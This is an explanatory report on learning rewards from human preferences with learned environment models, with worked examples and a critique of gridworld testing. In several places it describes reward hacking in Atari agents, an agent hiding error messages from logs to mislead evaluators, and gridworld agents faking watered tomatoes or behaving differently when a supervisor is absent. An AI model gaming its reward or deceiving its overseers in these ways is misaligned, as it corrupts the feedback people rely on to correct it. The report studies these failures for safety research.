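# Testing claims about preference learning with learned environment models, from gridworlds to 3D tasks

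## Learning rewards from people and learning a model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it tries to maximise the total. Normally a designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers. This works for Go, where winning is easy to define, but less well for driving or housework, where a sensible-looking rule can reward behaviour nobody wanted. Reward inference instead uses what people say or do to work out a reward function that represents what they want. A small family of methods also learns a model of the environment. These methods train a model to predict what happens after each action, use it to simulate behaviour, show that behaviour to people, and train a reward function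 on their feedback.

### A car on a road

Two of the main studies of these methods use Car Racing, a video game viewed from above in which a car has to follow a winding road without straying onto the grass. The agent receives a colour image and controls the steering, gas and brake.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states $d_0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A single screen image of the car is not quite a state, because the road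 beyond the edge of the picture also matters, so predictors for this game usually keep some memory of earlier frames.

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H)$, and a segment is a short piece of one. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards discounted:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h).$$

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on the car task by giving +10 for each new patch of road and −1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb. A car that covers two new patches and then touches the grass earns 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 without discounting, or 10 + 9 − 0.81 = 18.19 with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

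A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In a gridworld, a small environment of discrete cells, a computer can list every state and calculate that policy exactly. When the inputs are images and steering is continuous, it can only approximate the policy.

The rest of this report uses two learned functions that are easy to confuse. The reward model, $\hat r(s, a)$, predicts the reward a person would give to a state and action. The environment model, $\hat f(s, a)$, predicts the next state, and papers also call it a dynamics model, a world model or a learned simulator. If the car turns left at speed, the environment model predicts that it will end up on the grass, and the reward model predicts how much a person would dislike that. Model-based learning uses an environment model to plan or to generate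 experience, while model-free learning doesn't use one.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Few people could put a consistent number on one second of driving. Most can watch two clips and say which is better, and that statement is a pairwise preference. To train a reward model on such statements, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r$ over the steps of segment $\sigma$. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

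$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\hat R(\sigma^2) - \hat R(\sigma^1)\right)}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip of the car a return of 2 and the second a return of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73.

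Training compares these predictions with what people actually chose. Let $\mu$ be 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss over all the recorded comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \left[\, \mu \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1 - \mu) \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right].$$

This pair adds $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss if the person chose the first clip, and about 1.31 if they chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is $\hat P - \mu$, so a surprising answer changes the reward model more (a slope of magnitude 0.73) than an expected one (0.27). A tie moves the two returns closer together.

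The formula depends only on the difference in returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Adding a constant to the reward of every step therefore changes no comparison between segments of equal length. The constant is harmless if all episodes last equally long. But if the agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus per step rewards it for continuing, and comparisons of equal-length segments would not reveal this. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy, but it raises the 0.73 to 0.88, so the size of the learned rewards partly reflects how consistently the person answers.

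A preference also applies to a whole clip. If the car touches the grass in the eighteenth frame, the person's answer doesn't identify that frame. The reward model has to learn from many overlapping comparisons that the grass explains the choices, rather than the bend before it or the colour of the kerb.

### Preference learning without an environment model

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to two independent proposals from 2011. Six years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep neural networks by running three processes side by side. In the first, the agent acted in the environment and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the predicted reward. The second drew pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person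 to compare. The third refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the loss above, modified to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time because a tired rater can misjudge even an obvious pair.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, answers from people were between half as efficient and just as efficient as answers from a simulated user (a program that answers from the known reward function), except on one task, where they did clearly better. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the best-known demonstration, which had no reward function to copy, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves supplied in under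 an hour.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recorded human play to the comparisons. The recordings gave the agent a reasonable starting policy, so its first clips were worth comparing. With up to 6,800 labels per game, mostly from a simulated user, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Human contractors did about as well as the simulated user in most games and clearly worse in three. This was partly because contractors tried to encourage exploration by favouring clips in which the agent headed somewhere promising, and the resulting reward model trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

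Both studies also tested training without fresh feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. This is called reward hacking, where behaviour scores highly on the reward model but not on what the person wants. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that the comparisons never covered, and the reward model can be badly wrong there. This change in situations is an example of distribution shift. When feedback continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking, because people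 could mark down each exploit once it appeared in the clips.

But in a model-free method, the agent must carry out an exploit in the environment before anyone can say that it was bad. This is harmless in Pong, but a real car would have to leave the road before anyone could say that leaving it was bad.

Since then, human feedback has become a standard tool for training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the core methods grew into a broader set of techniques applied after a model's initial training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers feedback from AI systems instead of people, and methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

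### The model-based loop

An environment model lets people judge behaviour that has not happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the basic scheme with its algorithm ReQueST, and later studies vary it. For the car, the scheme works as follows.

1. Gather experience. Someone or something drives, and a recorder stores states, actions and next states. Nobody gives rewards. Reddy and colleagues used random driving; recordings of careful human drivers would also do. (The "real" environment in these studies is itself a game or a simulator, standing in for a road.)
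2. Train the environment model. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error between predicted and recorded next states, $\sum (s' - \hat f(s, a))^2$. With images, an encoder network first compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns it back into a picture.
3. Imagine trajectories. Starting from some state, the environment model predicts the result of an action, then takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next action, and so on until it has produced a clip.
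4. Ask people about the clips.
5. Train the reward model on the answers.
6. Plan, using the environment model to predict where each course of action leads and the reward model to score it.
7. Act in the real environment.

ReQueST repeats steps 3 to 5 until the person is satisfied with the reward model, and only then lets the agent act. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023), the agent plans and acts while the person is still answering questions, and the clips are by-products of its planning. Kazantzidis and colleagues dropped the repetition. A person drives inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, both well and badly, and all the clips come from that one session.

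The studies also differ in the kind of feedback used in step 4 and in who gave it. Liu and colleagues used pairwise preferences, all from a simulated user. Kazantzidis and colleagues collected pairwise preferences, and the reasons for them, from real people. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), contractors drew a curve of how the reward should rise and fall over a clip. Those last two studies don't use the Bradley-Terry formula, so their results bear on preference learning only indirectly.

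For steps 6 and 7 all four studies use model-predictive control. From the current state $s$, the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward over the next $H$ steps,

$$\max_{a_0, \dots, a_H} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_0 = s, \quad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t),$$

then executes only the beginning of that sequence, observes where the car really is, and plans again. The simplest way to search is to generate many random action sequences and keep the best. The cross-entropy method, which Liu and colleagues use, samples a batch of sequences, keeps the top scorers, samples a new batch around them and repeats. How much to execute before replanning is a design choice. The planner in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) executes a single action each time, while Rahtz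 and colleagues executed 50 steps of a 100-step plan. Frequent replanning costs computation, but as *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains, it keeps prediction errors from piling up, because every new plan starts from an observed state. If the car has drifted half a metre wide of the forecast in a bend, the next plan begins from the drifted position.

### Claimed benefits and the main cost

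One claim for the loop is that it needs fewer interactions with the real environment. Liu and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE, a model-free preference learner, in a two-dimensional maze, giving each 60 comparisons. Their method reached the goal in every test after 30 training trajectories, while PEBBLE needed 200. Those figures exclude the 1,000 trajectories used to learn the environment model and the 150 used in PEBBLE's exploration phase. With these included, the model-based method used 1,030 trajectories and PEBBLE used 350. The model-based method needs fewer only if the same environment model is reused for other people or tasks, which is how Liu and colleagues justify the extra trajectories. On these figures, if PEBBLE could also reuse its exploration, the model-based method would use fewer trajectories in total from the sixth user on. The model-based method compared better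 with PEBBLE when the agent saw the maze as an image. It succeeded in 25% of tests after 2,800 trajectories in all, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 8,300.

The claim about safety is stronger in principle. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a model-free agent has to drive the car off a cliff in order to learn not to. In the loop, the car goes off the cliff only in a predicted video, which a person marks down. Some danger remains because step 1 still takes place in the real environment, where random driving will take the car onto the grass. Reddy and colleagues concede this, but reply that one round of risky data collection can serve many later tasks, or that safe demonstrations could replace it.

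The loop also lets the learner ask about rare situations. A model-free learner can ask only about what its agent happens to do, and a car that mostly keeps to the middle of the road yields very few clips of skids. With an environment model, imagined trajectories can start from a skid. Reddy and colleagues tested this with a trap in the corner of a map. The agent started in the opposite corner and almost never reached the trap. Methods confined to real trajectories never learned about it, whereas the simulated user could label imagined positions inside it.

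The environment model's predictions contain errors, which accumulate because each prediction becomes input to the next. If the predicted edge of the road shifts by one pixel per step, always in the same direction, it will move 50 pixels over a 50-step clip, most of the width of a 64-pixel image. The person then judges a blur, or driving that could not happen. Planning makes the problem worse because the planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted total reward, so it tends to select cases where the environment model's errors make the outcome look better. If the model wrongly predicts that a patch of grass will turn into road, a route across the grass gets a high predicted total even if the reward model scores grass and road perfectly.

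Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes an attempt to repair it with preferences about the environment model's predictions. In models that had already gone through ordinary training, 1,600 labels reduced the errors. Preferences were a poor replacement for recorded experience, since training from scratch took about a million labels, all from a program, to match the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions gave. The source of a failure is also not obvious from the behaviour. A car may drive onto the grass because its reward model scores grass too highly or because its environment model predicted road.

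## Stating a claim about reward inference so that an experiment can refute it

Even if the environment model predicts perfectly, a car can still drive onto the grass. The comparisons may not have determined the value of grass, the raters may not choose between clips as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, or the planner may have found a route whose predicted reward is too high. The claim "the agent learned what people want" contains at least six narrower claims, and each needs its own test.

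| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The feedback determines the reward | Two reward functions predict the same answers to every comparison in the data but choose different behaviour somewhere the agent has to act |
| The assumed model of the person is close enough | People who know the true reward answer new comparisons at rates far from the predicted ones, and the learned behaviour stays wrong however many comparisons they add |
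| The learned reward holds up in new situations | A frozen reward model orders trajectories from new starts or layouts much less accurately than familiar ones |
| The learned reward withstands optimisation | A harder search against a frozen reward model raises the predicted return and lowers the true return |
| The learner can get dangerous states right without visiting them | The reward model misjudges the danger until someone visits it in the real environment, even if only to train the environment model |
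| Fewer questions suffice | A rival method with the same amount of real experience reaches the same true return on as few answers |

Most of these tests require knowing the true return, so the researcher has to write down a reward, hide it from the learner, and either let a program answer from it or teach people the scoring rules. The researcher also has to define "far from" and "much less accurately" numerically before the experiment starts. For instance, a researcher might require that the learned policy lose no more than 0.5 points of true return on average over 100 new starts.

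A method can pass one test and fail another. The Atari reward models of Ibarz and colleagues worked while feedback continued, but new agents exploited them once they were frozen. Liu and colleagues' maze results are evidence about how many questions a method needs but not about how people choose, because a program gave every answer. If such a program generates its answers with the same formula that the reward model assumes, the assumption about how the "person" chooses is correct by construction, and the experiment cannot refute it.

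The tests for new situations and for optimisation are easy to mix up. A planner steers towards the reward model's mistakes, so the trajectories for a test of new situations should come from people, or from a policy that never used the reward model. The test of optimisation should run in the real environment or an exact copy, because otherwise errors in the learned environment model might cause a fall in true return.

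### What comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner could know given unlimited answers from a person who fits the assumed model exactly. It groups together all the reward functions that would produce identical data. No algorithm can use the data to choose between reward functions in the same group, but this matters only if they lead to different behaviour.

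If the person always picks the clip with the higher return, comparisons give an ordering of the clips. That is enough to find the best route in a game without chance, but not to choose between gambles. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) give an example in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. A person consistently ranks three outcomes in the same order. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and the other leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the ranking and make the gamble worth −0.25. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 also fit it and make the gamble worth +0.25. The middle outcome is worth 0 in both cases, so the best action depends on which rewards the learner happens to infer.

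Oddly, a person who makes mistakes is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $p$ is the fraction of times that people choose segment 1 over segment 2, then

$$R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Skalse and colleagues point out that this calculation works only if the mistakes have exactly the assumed form and the researcher asks about each pair often enough to estimate $p$.

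How much the differences pin down depends on which clips people may compare. If clips can start anywhere and have any length, including a single step against no steps at all, the comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can happen. If people compare only whole trajectories from the usual starting positions, two freedoms remain. The reward of any transition that the agent can't reach from those positions can take any value. The reward can also change by potential shaping,

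$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is a function of the state with the same value at every starting position. Take $\gamma = 1$ and let $\Phi$ be 5 in bends and 0 elsewhere. The car then earns 5 extra on entering a bend and loses 5 on leaving it, so a trip that starts and ends on a straight has the same return as before. Potential shaping never changes the best policy. But someone who inspected the reward model would think that people liked bends, and a short clip ending in mid-bend would show that they don't.

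Extra feedback closes other gaps. Comparisons of equal-length segments can't reveal a constant bonus per step. To fix this, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds 50 pairs labelled by a program. With these pairs, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often on all the datasets tried. A more flexible reward model can introduce new gaps. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), the reward model predicts both an average and a spread for each response of a language model. Comparisons alone can't determine both, but comparisons combined with absolute judgements against two fixed thresholds can.

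The main reply to worries about identifiability is that much of the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues stress that a learner needs only a reward function whose optimal policies are correct, and in a fixed environment most kinds of feedback are enough to find one. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because of gambles like the one above. Their results also assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person, so a real dataset will leave more ambiguity than the theorems describe.

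### A trap that no comparison reached

Two reward functions for a small grid both give +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. They differ only in one cell, a trap, where the harsh reward subtracts 10 and the mild one subtracts nothing. No clip in the training comparisons enters the trap, so every clip has the same return under both rewards. The two rewards therefore have the same loss, and more comparisons of the same clips would not separate them.

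Now the agent starts somewhere new. A two-step route to the goal runs through the trap, and a detour takes six steps.

| Route | Harsh reward (trap −10) | Mild reward (trap 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, through the trap | 1 − 0.2 − 10 = −9.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Six steps, around it | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

The harsh reward favours the detour and the mild one favours the shortcut. An agent with the mild reward loses 9.6 points if the trap is bad, while an agent with the harsh reward loses only 0.4 if the trap is harmless. The data don't distinguish between the two rewards, so what a trained network predicts for the trap depends on how it happens to extrapolate. This refutes the claim that the feedback determined the reward, even if the reward model perfectly predicts every held-out comparison similar to those in training.

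With an environment model, the researcher can generate a clip that enters the trap and ask a person about it. It works better to compare the shortcut with 42 steps of wandering that never reach the goal, worth −4.2 under both rewards, than with the detour. A Bradley-Terry person picks the wandering over the shortcut 99.3% of the time under the harsh reward and the shortcut 99.3% of the time under the mild reward, so one answer changes the odds between the two rewards by a factor of about 150. If the choice is between the shortcut and the detour, the same person picks the detour more than 99.99% of the time under the harsh reward and 40% of the time under the mild reward. An answer of "detour" is then only about 2.5 times as likely under the harsh reward, which is weak evidence from a person who makes mistakes.

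In Skalse and colleagues' terms, an environment model lets people compare clips that start anywhere instead of whole trajectories from the usual starts, but the clips have to show the trap. If nobody entered the trap while gathering experience, the environment model may predict ordinary floor there. The person then sees the agent cross ordinary floor and approves, which supports the mild reward. Anyone claiming that dangers can be learned safely therefore has to count the visits from which the environment model learned what the danger looks like.

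A learned reward can also fail in an environment with no new cells if the odds of an action's outcomes change. Suppose that in training a turn keeps the car on the road nine times in ten and puts it on the grass once in ten. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations of good driving identify at most the average reward of such an action over its outcomes. Rewards of 1 for road and −9 for grass average zero, and so do rewards of −1 for road and 9 for grass. On an icy road where the odds are even, the first pair makes the turn worth −4 and the second makes it worth 4. Comparisons of clips avoid this problem because each clip shows which outcome occurred, but they still don't determine the reward of any outcome that was impossible in training.

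### The assumed model of the person

All these calculations assume that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour could therefore come from a person who cares about nothing and acts from habit, one who wants exactly what they do at each moment, or one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action.

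Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p, R)$, and the strange explanations are among the shortest because each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. They argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation needs much more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway this person's offers for chocolate and for wine. Negating both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

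Their theorem concerns observed behaviour, but its sign problem carries over to comparisons. Let $\beta$ measure how reliably the person picks the better clip, $\Delta R$ the difference in returns and $\sigma$ the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula. Then

$$\sigma(\beta \, \Delta R) = \sigma\big((-\beta)(-\Delta R)\big).$$

Someone who wants the car on the road and usually picks the better clip gives the same answers as someone who wants it on the grass and usually picks the worse one. Designers of reward learners rule out the second reading by fixing $\beta$ above zero, which assumes that people usually pick the better clip. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, and no number of answers can test it.

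They don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions, and a few might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. A critic can object that a similar construction would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial conditions. But a physicist loses nothing by adopting a strange split that predicts equally well, whereas an agent with the wrong split maximises the wrong reward. More practically, a researcher who assigns the reward in an experiment, for instance by paying people for the car's score, can measure the sign and size of their errors.

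The exact form of the errors matters too. Wang and colleagues suppose that people choose outcome 1 over outcome 2 70% of the time, 2 over 3 80% of the time, and 1 over 3 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight lines fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now offer a gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3. It is worth about −0.024 on the Bradley-Terry rewards and +0.005 on the others, so the two curves disagree about whether to prefer it to a certain outcome 2. (The printed proof has the 61% and the 39% the other way round, which makes the gamble bad in both cases.)

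Researchers can respond by changing the formula. One alternative assumes that people judge how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this regret model as better at identifying rewards than one based on summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to bring people's answers closer to the formula. Either way, the test is whether predicted and actual choice rates agree on comparisons the reward model has not seen.

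### When the person sees only part of the state

A person may also answer sincerely and consistently about something that didn't happen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file, instead of the full trajectory. Such a person forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about which trajectory $\tau$ produced it, and compares expected returns under that belief:

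$$\bar G(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, R(\tau).$$

Standard training treats $\bar G$ as the true return. In the grid example, the clip of the shortcut might blur the middle cell. A person who knows that a trap reduces the return by 10, and thinks there is a 2% chance that the blur hides one, values the shortcut at 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × (−9.2) = 0.6, which beats the detour's 0.4. If the cell is a trap, training will favour a route worth −9.2 because the person values it at 0.6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy scores better than the best policy would because the person overestimates it more. The person prefers the detour once they put the chance of a trap above 4%. At 10%, they value the shortcut at −0.2, and training will favour the detour even if the cell is safe. The agent then gives up real reward to look good, which is called overjustification.

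Lang and colleagues prove that, when a given state always looks the same to the person, any failure to learn a best policy from unlimited comparisons involves at least one of these. In their examples, a software assistant can hide error messages from the log. In trained toy versions of these examples, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

A possible remedy is to model the person's belief. If the learner knows that the person put the chance at 2%, and knows from other clips that the safe shortcut is worth 0.8, it can solve 0.6 = 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02$x$ and recover $x = -9.2$. Without those other clips it has one equation for two unknowns, and even unlimited answers leave a range of possible rewards. Lang and colleagues compared learners in four test cases, all with a simulated evaluator. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best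 policy in three cases, and ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the answers had not determined the returns. They also prove that, when the answers do determine the returns, small enough errors about the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. However, the errors about beliefs may have to be very small. In the grid example, assuming 3% instead of 2% changes the recovered value from −9.2 to about −5.9.

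Imagined clips create this problem even in a game where nothing is hidden, because the person sees only the decoder's images. An experimenter can measure the effect by asking about the same trajectories twice, once with the clip and once with the full state, and counting the answers that change. Wrong predictions can also distort the reward through the features used to learn it. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses rewards that are linear in known features of the state. In that setting, an inexact dynamics model leads to wrong beliefs about the hidden state, so the reward is fitted to the wrong features for each trajectory.

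### Whether preferences make learning harder

Wang and colleagues prove that learning from preferences need not be much harder than learning from rewards, even though rewards determine preferences and preferences don't always determine rewards. Their method sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person giving preferences. It keeps every reward function consistent with the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory and these functions all give roughly the same value, the method returns that value without consulting the person. Otherwise, it has the person compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, repeats the question enough times to estimate the size of the difference, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

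The algorithm then needs no more interactions with the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of questions is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures how complex the set of candidate reward functions is, $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in return into choice probabilities. The length of training doesn't appear. In a gridworld $d$ is roughly the number of state-action pairs, so a grid with twice as many cells may need four times as many questions.

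The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner knows the curve. The three-outcome examples above show why the curve must be known and must have a slope. Under Bradley-Terry the slope is never zero, but it falls exponentially as the difference in returns grows, from 0.197 at a difference of 1 to 0.000045 at a difference of 10. Since the bound contains $1/\alpha^2$, allowing differences of 10 instead of 1 multiplies it by about 19 million. The bound is only an upper limit, but the effect behind it is real. People will avoid a trap almost every time whether it lowers the return by 10 or 20, so their choices reveal little about the size of the penalty. Comparing short segments reduces this problem because it keeps the differences in return small.

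Wang and colleagues also consider preferences that no reward function can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. There may then be no best policy in the usual sense, so they look for a policy whose trajectories people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. They show that standard methods for two-player games can find it.

For the model-based loop, the theorem's most important assumption is that the person compares only trajectories the agent actually produced. Wang and colleagues note that people may find it hard to compare artificial ones, and the restriction applies even to a variant that learns an environment model and plans with it. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a modest number of questions can suffice, but it gives no guarantee when those questions are about imagined trajectories.

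## Choosing the environment: what gridworlds can and cannot settle

Readers can check the trap example by hand because it has only a few cells and two simple candidate rewards. In a driving task based on video of a winding road, nobody can calculate the best way to drive, list every situation the comparisons missed, or tell from a crash alone whether the reward model or the environment model was wrong. Researchers therefore often test ideas about reward inference in a gridworld first, but whether that test is enough depends on the claim.

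### What a small grid makes exact

Take a grid of 10 × 10 cells that contains an agent and one box. The two can occupy at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 combinations of positions, and four possible moves make that 39,600 state-action pairs. A computer can find the best policy by value iteration. It starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

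until the numbers stop changing. The result, $V^*(s)$, is the highest expected return from state $s$. In the trap grid, a cell one step from the goal is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The researcher can then measure exactly how many points a mistake loses by finding the best policy for the inferred reward and scoring it with the true reward. The 9.6 points lost by wrongly inferring the mild reward are an example. Neither luck in training nor a weak planner affects that figure.

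Gridworlds also make failures easier to trace. If the transition probabilities and the planner are exact, and a program answers the comparisons using the formula the learner assumes, then a bad policy must come from the choice of comparisons or from the inference. The researcher can then make one part inexact at a time, for instance by replacing the exact transition probabilities with learned ones. Each run takes little computation, so the researcher can repeat it a hundred times.

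A gridworld can refute a general claim as well as a larger environment can, because one counterexample, such as the trap, is enough. No result from a larger environment can change that.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

The best-known collection of such tests is DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which has small environments, at most 10 × 10, for eight safety problems. By default the agent loses one point per step, and several grids have a goal worth 50. Episodes last at most 100 steps. Each environment has a reward function $R$, which the agent observes, and a performance function $R^*$, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they are the same.

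In one specification problem, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a longer route pushes it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the environments, reports that the short route earns a reward of 45 but a performance of 35, while the longer one earns 43 on both. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the short route, gaining two points of reward but losing eight of performance. In another grid, the agent has to water tomatoes and is rewarded for the number that look watered. It can make every tomato look watered by standing in a cell with a bucket over its head.

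Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to collect plenty of reward but scored poorly on performance in the box and tomato grids, in a boat race they could exploit by moving back and forth over one tile, and in a grid that applied a penalty only while a supervisor was present. Both also did badly on some robustness problems. When a bridge over a lava lake moved by one cell between training and testing, average returns in the test grid were −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C.

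"AI Safety Gridworlds" favours such simple environments because they make learning easy and limit the number of things that could explain a result. It also proposes them as a minimum check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely somewhere complicated. It cautions that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none, and names 3D worlds with physics as a next step. Learning in the grids was still not entirely easy, as both agents needed a good deal of tuning. A2C was also unstable enough that the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the 20 training runs for each agent, so a grid removes doubts about the planner only if the planner is exact.

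The suite has no environment for reward learning because Leike and colleagues found the topic harder to specify as a gridworld. They suggested reward learning as a remedy for the specification problems, provided nobody gives feedback on the agent's behaviour in the evaluation grid, and they proposed asking people about hypothetical situations produced by a generative model. Two of them, Leike and Legg, later worked on ReQueST, which does this.

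A researcher can still turn the box grid into a preference experiment by having a program compare trajectories in other layouts using $R^*$ and keeping the original layout as the test. The scale of the rewards matters because it determines how often a Bradley-Terry user makes mistakes. The two routes differ by 8 points of performance, so the user would pick the safe one 99.97% of the time. Dividing all the rewards by 8 lowers this to 73% without changing which policy is best.

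### What the grid leaves out

In most gridworlds the agent receives the state directly, as a list of what each cell contains, so it does not have to infer the state from pixels. A reward model trained on images can come to depend on a shadow or the colour of the kerb, and fail when these change. These gridworlds have no such cues, so experiments in them cannot test whether errors of perception would make a learned reward fail in new situations.

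Gridworld experiments also often use tabular methods instead of neural networks. A tabular method keeps a separate number for each state-action pair, so a comparison reveals little about a cell that neither clip entered. A network generalises from each comparison to similar inputs, so a few thousand comparisons can cover an Atari game, but this also creates false high scores that a planner can find. A tabular result can therefore exaggerate the number of comparisons a large task needs and hide how poorly a reward model will hold up under optimisation. Researchers can use a network in a gridworld, as Leike and colleagues did with two hidden layers of 100 units. But training can cover nearly all the states of such a small world, in which case the network seldom has to generalise to unseen ones.

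The environment model is also unrealistically accurate. In a deterministic grid, trying every action once in every state gives a perfect model, so errors don't build up over an imagined clip and the planner has none to exploit. But the grid is an unfairly hard test of the claim that a learner can get dangerous states right without visiting them, because a table has no entry for an unvisited cell and can't generalise from similar ones.

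Short tasks make learning preferences from few questions look easier than it is. If the goal is ten moves away, a two-move clip shows a fifth of the route, but in a task of several thousand steps, the clips may all miss the decisive moment.

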